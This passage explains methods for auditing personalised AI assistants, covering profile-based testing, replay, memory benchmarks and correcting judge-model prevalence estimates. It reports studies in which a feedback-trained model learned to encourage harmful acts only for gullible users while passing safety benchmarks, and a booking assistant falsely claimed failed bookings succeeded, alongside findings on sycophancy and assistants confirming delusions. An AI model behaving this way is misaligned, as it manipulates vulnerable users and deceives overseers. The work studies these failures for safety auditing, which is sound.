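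Economists usually infer such values from choices instead. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms on behalf of a user in 240 dilemmas, then estimated how much each feature and the price contributed to the choices. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and each extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$300.

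The method failed for four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They strongly tended to pick the first room whatever its features, and some estimates implied that they preferred higher prices. The researchers left these models out of their main results. Their formula includes a constant for each position, which can account for a moderate preference for one position. But if a model always picks the first room, its choices contain no information about how it values views or prices. The estimated willingness to pay is then a ratio of two meaningless numbers, although it may still look like a reasonable price.

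The estimates for the larger models changed with information about the user. They rose when the user was a business traveller whose company paid or had a history of expensive choices, and fell when the user was a student on a budget or had a history of cheap choices. Much of this is what a good assistant should do, but it also means that a fitted utility describes a model in a particular context, and an auditor should state that context.

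### Checking a claim of bias

Suppose an auditor's fitted utilities imply that a model values a life in country A twice as much as one in country B. The table lists five checks to make before reporting this as a bias, with invented examples of results that would count against that conclusion.

| Check | What the auditor does | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Asks each question with the options in both positions | The model picks the first option in both orders for 70% of the pairs that compare A with B |
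| Wording | Refits the utilities for several wordings, including one that says what happens to the people in the other option | The rate falls from 2.0 to 1.1 |
| Indifference | Repeats the questions with a "no preference" option | The model chooses it for 90% of pairs with equal numbers of lives |
| Held-out fit | Predicts choices that played no part in the fitting, and reports close comparisons separately | Accuracy is 94% overall but 55% for A against B |
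| Behaviour | Gives the model a task in which the preference could affect the result | The country makes no difference, although another change to the prompt does |

The auditor should also give an interval for the rate. With a slope of 1, a gap of 0.7 ± 0.8 corresponds to a rate between 0.9 and 4.5. This range includes 1, so it doesn't establish which country the model favours.

If a claim passes the first four checks but fails the last, the auditor can still accurately report that the model favours outcome A over outcome B when asked to choose between them. The auditor would be wrong to add that the model will act on this preference.

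The behavioural test should resemble the harm the auditor is concerned about. For advice about aid, the auditor can ask the model to divide a budget between two clinics with identical descriptions, then swap their countries. If the clinic in country A receives 52% of the money on average, the model favours A in this task, but the result does not support a rate of two to one.

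## Comparing behaviour across user profiles in controlled tests

Most of the tests described so far were stateless, with no user profile attached. To find out whether a profile changes a model's answers, an auditor can send the same question with several profiles and compare the responses.

### Stateless answers and real sessions

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared stateless answers with those that real users receive. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. To get the stateless answers, the researchers sent the same prompts directly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any account or history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of stateless answers and Patagonia in 91%. In users'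 own sessions, the figures were 35% and 37%.

Four of the prompts came from benchmarks. On one of them, a medical question from MMLU, the users' sessions produced all four possible answers, a wider spread than in the stateless runs. But the researchers had picked these questions because the stateless answers already varied, so the result doesn't show how often a profile changes the answer to an ordinary question. Chat products also add their own instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

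To estimate the effect on a whole benchmark, Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users. The scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower with simulated users than in any stateless run. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with past conversations attached gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Some of these new answers would have appeared by chance, because an option that a model picks 20% of the time has about a 10% chance of being absent from one set of ten answers and present in the next. A second set of stateless runs would show how much of the 23% is due to chance.

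### Harm that reaches only a few users

A user's profile can also determine whether they receive a harmful answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some "gameable" users, whose background descriptions presented them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement.

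Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and sound advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice earns 1. This is only 0.04 more than giving everyone sound advice, but a reward-maximising policy would still target them.

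Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, in some runs up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores.

The experiment used simulated users and small, older models, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It shows that training on feedback can lead a model to target particular users, but not that any deployed assistant does this.

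A test can easily miss such a pattern. Suppose an assistant behaves harmfully in 60% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users, and in 0.1% of conversations with everyone else. The overall rate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 1.3%. The table compares four ways to allocate 100 test conversations, assuming the stateless rate is also 0.1%.

| Test | Chance of seeing no harm |
|---|---|
| 100 stateless conversations | 90% |
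| One conversation with each of 100 random users' profiles | 27% |
| Five conversations with each of 20 random users' profiles | 61% |
| Five conversations with each of 20 chosen profiles, one of them vulnerable | 1% |

Testing each profile several times helps only if the set includes a vulnerable one. A random sample of 20 users has a 67% chance of including nobody from the vulnerable 2%, which is why the third test does worse than the second. In the fourth test, the auditor deliberately includes a vulnerable profile, such as someone who is isolated, in distress or reliant on the assistant.

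Reporting each profile separately also makes the result easier to interpret. Three harmful conversations out of 100 look like a rare fault, but if all three are among the five held with one profile, that profile needs a closer look. Five conversations are too few to establish its rate of harm, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If 30 of 50 further conversations with that profile are harmful, the interval narrows to between 45% and 74%. The test doesn't measure how often the harm occurs in live use, because the auditor chose the profiles.

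### Choosing profiles and replaying conversations

Real accounts give the most realistic test, but the auditor can't control or even fully see what the assistant knows about each user. Synthetic profiles give full control and don't expose anyone's private information, but they may exaggerate differences. In the study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, short descriptions of invented users tended to produce even more varied recommendations than the real users' sessions did.

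Replay is a compromise between the two. The auditor takes a stored conversation, adds a test question, and has the model write the next answer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent an average of 90 queries each to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then attached each student's history to new questions and sent them to five models.

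Replay also lets a developer compare an old model with its replacement. Suppose both versions answer the last message in 200 stored conversations, each from a different user. The old version gives 10 harmful answers and the new one gives 24. In 6 conversations both answers are harmful, in 4 only the old one is, and in 18 only the new one is. The comparison depends on the 22 conversations where only one version's answer is harmful. If both versions were equally likely to give a harmful answer, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

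A replayed conversation contains answers from the old model, and the new one may imitate them. The user might also have written different messages in response to the new model. Replay is therefore most reliable for testing the next answer, and less reliable when the auditor continues a long conversation with a simulated user. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might have differed if another model had produced the histories. They removed exchanges that mentioned GPT or ChatGPT to avoid confusing the other models.

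Replays can fail altogether. Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense with 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers excluded those replays from its results. An auditor should report such failures separately, since a model that breaks down with long histories has a serious fault even if its remaining answers are good.

The students had agreed to take part and could delete exchanges. A developer replaying customers' conversations also needs permission to use them.

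### Varying the profile and the memory separately

If an assistant becomes more sycophantic when it has both a user's profile and past conversations, the auditor has to find out which of them is responsible. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test, PRISK, that separates their effects. The model answers each question under four conditions: with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both.

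The profile lists ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. The memories are passages from invented past conversations on related subjects. None contains the answer to the question, because the aim is to test whether irrelevant information changes the model's behaviour. A memory that contained the answer would instead test whether the model can find information.

A judge model scored how far each answer moved towards the user's preferences, compared with a general answer. The table gives the scores for five of the 13 models. A score of 100 means the answer did not move towards the user's preferences.

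| Model | No user information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 46.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |

The fourth condition combines the profile and the memories, which shows whether their effects add up. For GPT-5.4-mini, the profile alone lowers the score by 34.9 points and the memories alone by 27.6. If the effects added up, the score with both would be 37.0, but it is 20.3. An auditor who tested only one source at a time would therefore underestimate the combined effect. For Qwen3-32B, adding the effects would give a score of 4.5, but the actual score is 44.9.

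Wang, Wu and colleagues also fitted a regression to the judge's original scores, which ran from 1 to 5. The profile lowered the score by 2.08 points and the memories lowered it by 0.56. With both present, the score was 0.33 points higher than the sum of these two effects would predict. They conclude that the combined effect levels off. The scale's minimum may partly explain this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.9 with the profile alone and adding memories can hardly lower it further.

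To check whether the profile's content mattered, the researchers reversed the user's stated preference. The answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a difference between the answers given to two unrelated users, because only the preference changed.

PRISK also measures whether a profile narrows the advice a user receives. The researchers collected all the options that a model suggested for a question across 50 invented users, then marked which ones would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4's answers included 87.4% of the useful options when it had no user information, but 34.2% when it had a profile.

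The missing options can depend on a user's traits. For each option, the researchers calculated

exclusion gap = exclusion rate for users with the trait − exclusion rate for users without it,

counting only users for whom the option would be useful. If an assistant leaves a suitable engineering course out of 60% of its answers to women and 35% of its answers to men, the gap is 25 percentage points. In a small set of profiles, the women might also differ from the men in age or profession. To test gender itself, the auditor can use pairs of profiles that differ only in gender.

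The results depend on the judge model. Six human annotators checked a sample of 102 records and agreed with the judge's assessments in about 84 to 90% of cases. The judge can't establish that a change harmed the user, because the user may have wanted a response closer to their preferences.

### Controls for irrelevant information

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour even if it contains nothing about the user. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten scenarios adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the original poster at fault in every case. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

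The researchers compared answers given with no context, with unrelated conversations of matching length, with a student's own conversations, and with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The last three columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
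| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a student's conversations raised sycophancy by 12 points, but unrelated conversations raised it by 9. Without the unrelated conversations as a control, an auditor might have attributed the whole increase to information about the student. Claude Sonnet 4 became 33 points more sycophantic with memory profiles but only 2 points more with the conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

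The 45-point increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro needs two qualifications. It is the estimate for participants who were neither men nor liberal, only eight of the 38, because the regression had separate terms for those two groups. Those terms were not significant, but a study this small could miss sizeable differences. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may affect sycophancy more than the information about the user does.

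A better control for a memory profile is the profile of another, randomly chosen user, as suggested earlier for personalised reward models. It needs the same instruction and a similar length as the profile being tested. It should also be irrelevant to the question, because a relevant profile may have an effect of its own.

The effect of a user's information also depends on the task. The students rated how closely Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT 4.1 Mini's explanations of political issues matched their own views. Attaching the students' conversations did not significantly increase the match on average, but it did when the model had inferred the student's politics accurately.

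### Checking that memory still helps

An assistant could pass all these tests by ignoring what it knows about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both harmful and helpful uses of memory. It has 200 cases where an irrelevant memory might leak into the answer, 200 where a stored belief might lead to sycophancy, and 100 where the model needs a memory to answer well.

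Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. These rates don't estimate how often users encounter the problem, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also generated three answers per case and counted the case as a failure if any of them was bad. If every answer had a 22% chance of leaking a memory, 53% of cases would fail under this rule.

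As a control for leakage, the researchers swapped the memories between cases, and failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The leaks therefore depended on which memories the model had, not just on whether it had any. The researchers also placed 150 of the questions at the end of longer simulated conversations, and failure rates stayed close to those for single questions.

In the helpful cases, GPT-4o failed to make full use of relevant memories 53% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do so only 2% of the time. Judged on leakage alone, GPT-4o would seem slightly better, because it leaked memories in 13% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked them in 18%.

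The same trade-off appeared when the researchers gave models only the memories most similar to the question. The strictest setting lowered the average leakage rate from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures from 20% to 97% in cases where memory was helpful. An auditor who tests a correction should therefore include questions that require memory.

### Changes that build up over days

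Comparing answers doesn't show how personalisation affects people over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in a randomised trial. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions in one group, had a summary of each participant's survey answers in another, and had no personal information in a control group.

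Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. They also came to see it as more competent and useful. The increases did not differ significantly between the groups, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them to repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Without the control group, the researchers could have mistaken these increases for effects of memory. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't fully separate the effect of using one from other changes over the week, such as growing used to the daily questionnaires.

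Personalisation did affect some outcomes. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not report disclosing more. After the study, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those in the control group.

Both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, but it already had the instruction to personalise. The researchers suggest this instruction may explain the difference. Adding a control group with the instruction but no personal information would test this directly.

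### Wanted adaptation and harm

Users often want an assistant to adapt to them, so a difference between profiles is not necessarily a fault. For each question, the auditor needs to decide in advance how the answers may differ between profiles.

| Question | What the profile may change | What should stay the same | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact with a correct answer | Level of detail and examples | The answer | Accuracy with each profile |
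| Whether the user was in the wrong | Tone, and the weight given to relevant facts about the user | The judgement, if no relevant fact has changed | Share of answers that find no fault, with each profile |
| A disputed political issue | How much background to explain | The range of views and how fairly the answer presents them | The same question with the user's politics reversed |
| A recommendation | The choice and order of options, to suit stated tastes | Access to useful options that don't fit a group stereotype | Exclusion gap for each trait |
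| Health or safety | Advice that depends on a relevant fact, such as an allergy | Necessary warnings | Profiles with and without the relevant fact |

The rules can require answers to differ between user profiles as well as forbid it. If a user's profile lists a penicillin allergy, an answer about antibiotics that ignores the allergy is a failure, even if it matches the answer given without a profile word for word. If a user asks for one side of a political argument, the assistant should provide it regardless of the political views recorded in their profile.

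An assistant can stop mentioning a user's politics and still take their side, so checking its answers for references to the profile isn't enough to tell whether it is following these rules. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the user information was necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but its score for resisting the user's preferences rose only from 0.4 to 21.0.

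### Harms that users recognise in the interaction

All these rules assume that an auditor can define harm before the test. Cha (2026) disputes this in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*. The paper concerns harms that people can recognise and report from their own experience. It sets aside slurs, explicit stereotypes and other outputs that almost everyone agrees are harmful.

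Cha argues that common audits rest on three mistaken assumptions: that researchers can specify harm without observing real interactions, that all members of a group experience harm in the same way, and that harm doesn't change over time. For example, a user might at first appreciate recommendations for food from their own culture but later find them reductive, while another member of the same group might never object. A judge model that gave each recommendation one score would miss both the change over time and the difference between users.

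Better tests can address part of this objection. Replay uses real histories, reporting results for individuals shows disagreement within a group, and a study over several days can detect some changes. But an auditor can't use any of these methods to learn how a particular person will interpret an answer, and has to ask that person instead.

Cha proposes that users should be able to mark a harmful answer during a conversation, explain the problem if they wish, and see their feedback affect later answers. She acknowledges that people whose needs differ from the assistant's defaults would have to make more corrections, and might have to reveal their religion, health or income to explain what was wrong. For example, if 2% of answers bother a user who fits the defaults and 10% bother one who doesn't, then over 500 answers the first user would have 10 problems to report and the second would have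 50.

Cha suggests reducing this work by letting users adopt or reject descriptions of harm written by others with similar experiences. Reporting would be voluntary, and users could refuse personalisation altogether. She acknowledges that people may not trust the company collecting the reports, and that others could misuse the system.

Controlled tests can also catch problems that a system relying on user reports could miss. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the vulnerable users gave positive ratings to the answers that harmed them. In another of their settings, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and users could not see the error when they rated the answer.

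An auditor can use users' complaints to decide what to test. If several people object that an assistant recommends restaurants according to their ethnicity, the auditor can write synthetic profiles that differ only in ethnicity and ask for a recommendation with each. Users then don't have to keep proving the same problem, and the test doesn't need the personal details of the people who complained.

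## Estimating how often harm occurs in live conversations

A developer has to examine conversations from actual use to estimate how many users a harmful behaviour affects, because controlled tests don't measure this. The developer defines the behaviour, samples conversations, classifies them with a judge model and compares the judge's classifications with people's. The developer then corrects the estimate for the judge's errors and breaks it down by topic, setting and kind of user.

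Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, carried out most of these steps on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

### Defining the behaviour

Sharma and colleagues studied how often an assistant might weaken people's hold on their own beliefs and choices. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which takes three forms.

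| Form | What happens | Example at the severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that involve their values | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

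Each form has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic, for example, is mild reality distortion. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They call this actualised disempowerment. Deferring to an expert or losing a skill does not count in itself.

A rate also needs a unit, which can be the message, the conversation or the user. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and 10 of those people have one harmful conversation each. The rate is 1% of users but 0.05% of conversations, so one developer's rate per user is not directly comparable with another's rate per conversation.

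### Sampling and classifying with Clio

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sampling conversations gives more weight to people who use Claude often. Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), removed that weighting by reducing a sample of 1 million conversations to about 639,000 from different users.

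To avoid reading private conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a four-stage version of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with language models. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations barely relevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not want to count failing to empower such users as a fault. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

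A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations on each scale. In the third stage, it wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour. In the last stage, software converted the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It grouped similar embeddings with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres. A language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotations.

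The researchers therefore saw rates and summaries instead of individual transcripts. The analysis of moderate or severe reality distortion, for example, divided 7,200 conversations into 132 groups, an average of 55 each. A summary of 55 conversations reveals much less about any one person than a summary of one would. But researchers can't open a conversation to check a surprising result. During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that some summaries did not perfectly match the underlying transcripts.

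### Checking the judge against people

A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with those of the judge, Opus 4.5. The judge chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is lenient because if the labeller chose "mild" and the judge chose "moderate", the judge was within one level but still added a conversation to the "moderate or severe" total.

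The researchers had also deliberately included many severe cases. This helps test whether the judge recognises them, but provides little evidence of how often it flags ordinary conversations. Even if a judge raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%, more than 70 times the study's reported rate of severe reality distortion potential.

In a separate check of the screening stage on 5,000 other conversations, the small model removed 12% of those that the full classification rated moderate or severe on any scale. Both checks used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which may differ from ordinary use.

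### Correcting for a judge's errors

When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate judge can raise more false alarms than true ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful. The judge flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the result for 100,000 conversations.

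| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of conversations, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of its flags are right. In general,

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

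true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, as it should.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. If the developer believed it was 99.1%, the same flags would give an estimated rate of 0.21%. At 98.9%, the estimate would fall below zero. If people label 1,000 harmless conversations and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%, which is far too wide for this purpose.

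For rare behaviours, it is usually better for people to check a sample of the flagged conversations. If they check 300 of the 1,089 flags and confirm 25, the developer can estimate that about 90 flags are correct, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 130. Missed cases are harder to count. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has a 90% chance of containing none of the 10 that the judge missed, and in that case the developer could not rule out a miss rate of 0.3%, or about 300 conversations. Sampling more heavily from conversations that the judge nearly flagged would help.

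A second judge can also remove false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 10 of the 999 wrong ones, so 89% of the remaining flags will be right. In practice, two language models may misclassify the same conversations, particularly if they come from the same family.

### How common disempowerment potential was

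Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of the Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of value judgement and action distortion were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

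The researchers did not correct the rates for the judge's errors. Even if every flag behind the 0.076% rate were a false alarm, the combined screening and classification would have a specificity of about 99.92% for this behaviour, so its specificity must be at least that high. But we can't tell from this figure what share of the flags were correct. With a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be 0.084% if there were no false alarms, and 0.051% if the system wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless conversations. The researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

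Moderate cases were more common. The researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 13,172 for action distortion. If all of these came from the main sample, the rates would be about 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, as did about 5% of those on healthcare or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

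In conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude endorsed what the user already believed more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. In one group of conversations, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" while treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user. These conversations tended to escalate, with users building on each endorsement. Action distortion usually involved complete scripts, such as romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

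The judge flagged signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, of actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and of actualised value judgement distortion in none. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because many users would never return to say that they regretted something. But false alarms could make the rates too high, and the researchers had only a handful of positive examples for checking this part of the judge. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would account for about two-fifths of the reality distortion estimate. The 95% interval for that estimate, 0.045% to 0.052%, reflects only sampling error.

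#### Factors that accompany it

The researchers also rated four conditions that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential and signs of actualised disempowerment both generally became more common as each condition became more severe. Authority and attachment were most strongly associated with actualised disempowerment.

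These associations don't show that attachment causes disempowerment. The same judge also rated both from the same transcript, so if an emotional writing style leads it to give higher ratings on every scale, some of the association will come from the judge.

#### The trend and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback to study how disempowerment potential changed from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

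The increase began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback. Better models could also raise the rate by giving people fewer ordinary faults to report. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and the other 950 fall to 475, the same 50 make up 9.5% of rated conversations instead of 5%.

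Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each form of disempowerment. They also did so for conversations with actualised reality distortion, which suggests that they did not notice it. Ratings were well below average for actualised action distortion, where the signs often included regret. A developer who used thumbs-up ratings to measure harm could therefore mistake some of the most harmful conversations for good ones.

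Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model, like the users, scored disempowering answers more highly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and applied best-of-N with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates did not change the share of disempowering answers much. This reward model would not strongly encourage disempowering answers, but developers couldn't rely on it to remove them either. The judge in this experiment was noisy, so a small effect is still possible.

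### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's 2026 study measured a more common behaviour in a narrower set of conversations. From the 639,000 conversations, a classifier selected about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

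It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 38% of those on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore worked on relationships first, although the rate for spirituality was higher. People asked for guidance in only about 6% of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance conversations made up about 0.5% of the sample. This figure doesn't include sycophancy in other conversations, such as requests for feedback on code.

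Claude was also sycophantic more often when users challenged it, in 18% of conversations compared with 9% when they did not. Users challenged it in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If the rates of 18% and 9% applied to every topic, the extra challenges would raise the relationship figure by only (0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9), or about half a percentage point. Something else must explain most of the difference, perhaps that Claude hears only one side of a dispute or responds more strongly to pressure on this topic.

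Judge errors could also distort the comparison between topics. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% on every topic and a specificity of 95% on most, but a specificity of only 80% on spirituality because it sometimes labels respect for a user's faith as sycophancy. The corrected rate for spirituality would be about 26% instead of 38%. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of judgements by hand, using conversations that people had shared as feedback. To compare topics reliably, a developer would need enough human labels to estimate the judge's errors on each topic.

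After Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios, it tested them on parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. These rates don't estimate prevalence because the researchers chose conversations that already contained sycophancy. Other changes between the two models may also have contributed to the improvement.

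### Mental health emergencies

OpenAI's latest published estimates of mental health emergencies among ChatGPT users appear to be those of October 2025.

| Possible signs | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

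These figures describe only users' apparent condition, and a person in crisis may still receive a good answer. To estimate how often harmful answers occur, a developer must multiply the share of messages that show a crisis by the share of those that the assistant handles badly. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts and the assistant handles 2% of those badly, 0.001% of all messages get a bad answer.

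OpenAI estimates that 65 to 80% fewer answers fell short of its rules after an update, but it did not publish the rates in live use before and after. A 65% reduction could therefore mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did report failure rates on difficult test conversations, but cautions that they don't represent ordinary use.

Deciding what counts as a bad answer can also be hard. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed 71 to 77% of the time. If experts disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whose ratings the developer uses. Developers could have several clinicians rate each answer and report results separately for the answers on which the clinicians agree.

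OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools will change. A developer can measure the effect of such a change by classifying the same sample of conversations with both the old and new methods. If the old method gives 0.15% and the new one 0.20%, the change in method explains the difference. Outside researchers can't make this check without access to the conversations. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) argues that the companies' secrecy is a major reason why so little is known. Sharma and colleagues did publish their classification prompts, so other companies can apply the same definitions to their own assistants.

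### Breaking results down without exposing users

An overall rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to harm only the most easily influenced users. Developers can break down results by topic, language, conversation length and model version with little additional information about people. To break them down by age, religion or health, developers must ask users for personal details or infer them from conversations. Inference is intrusive and often wrong, and a list of users labelled as vulnerable would be dangerous if it leaked.

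Small groups also produce imprecise results. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 cases. A group that accounts for 1% of the conversations would have about 11, and the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 0.04% to 0.13%. Describing those 11 conversations might also let someone recognise a person. The developer could refuse to publish any result based on fewer than, say, 50 cases, but this would hide the results for groups too small to affect the overall rate.

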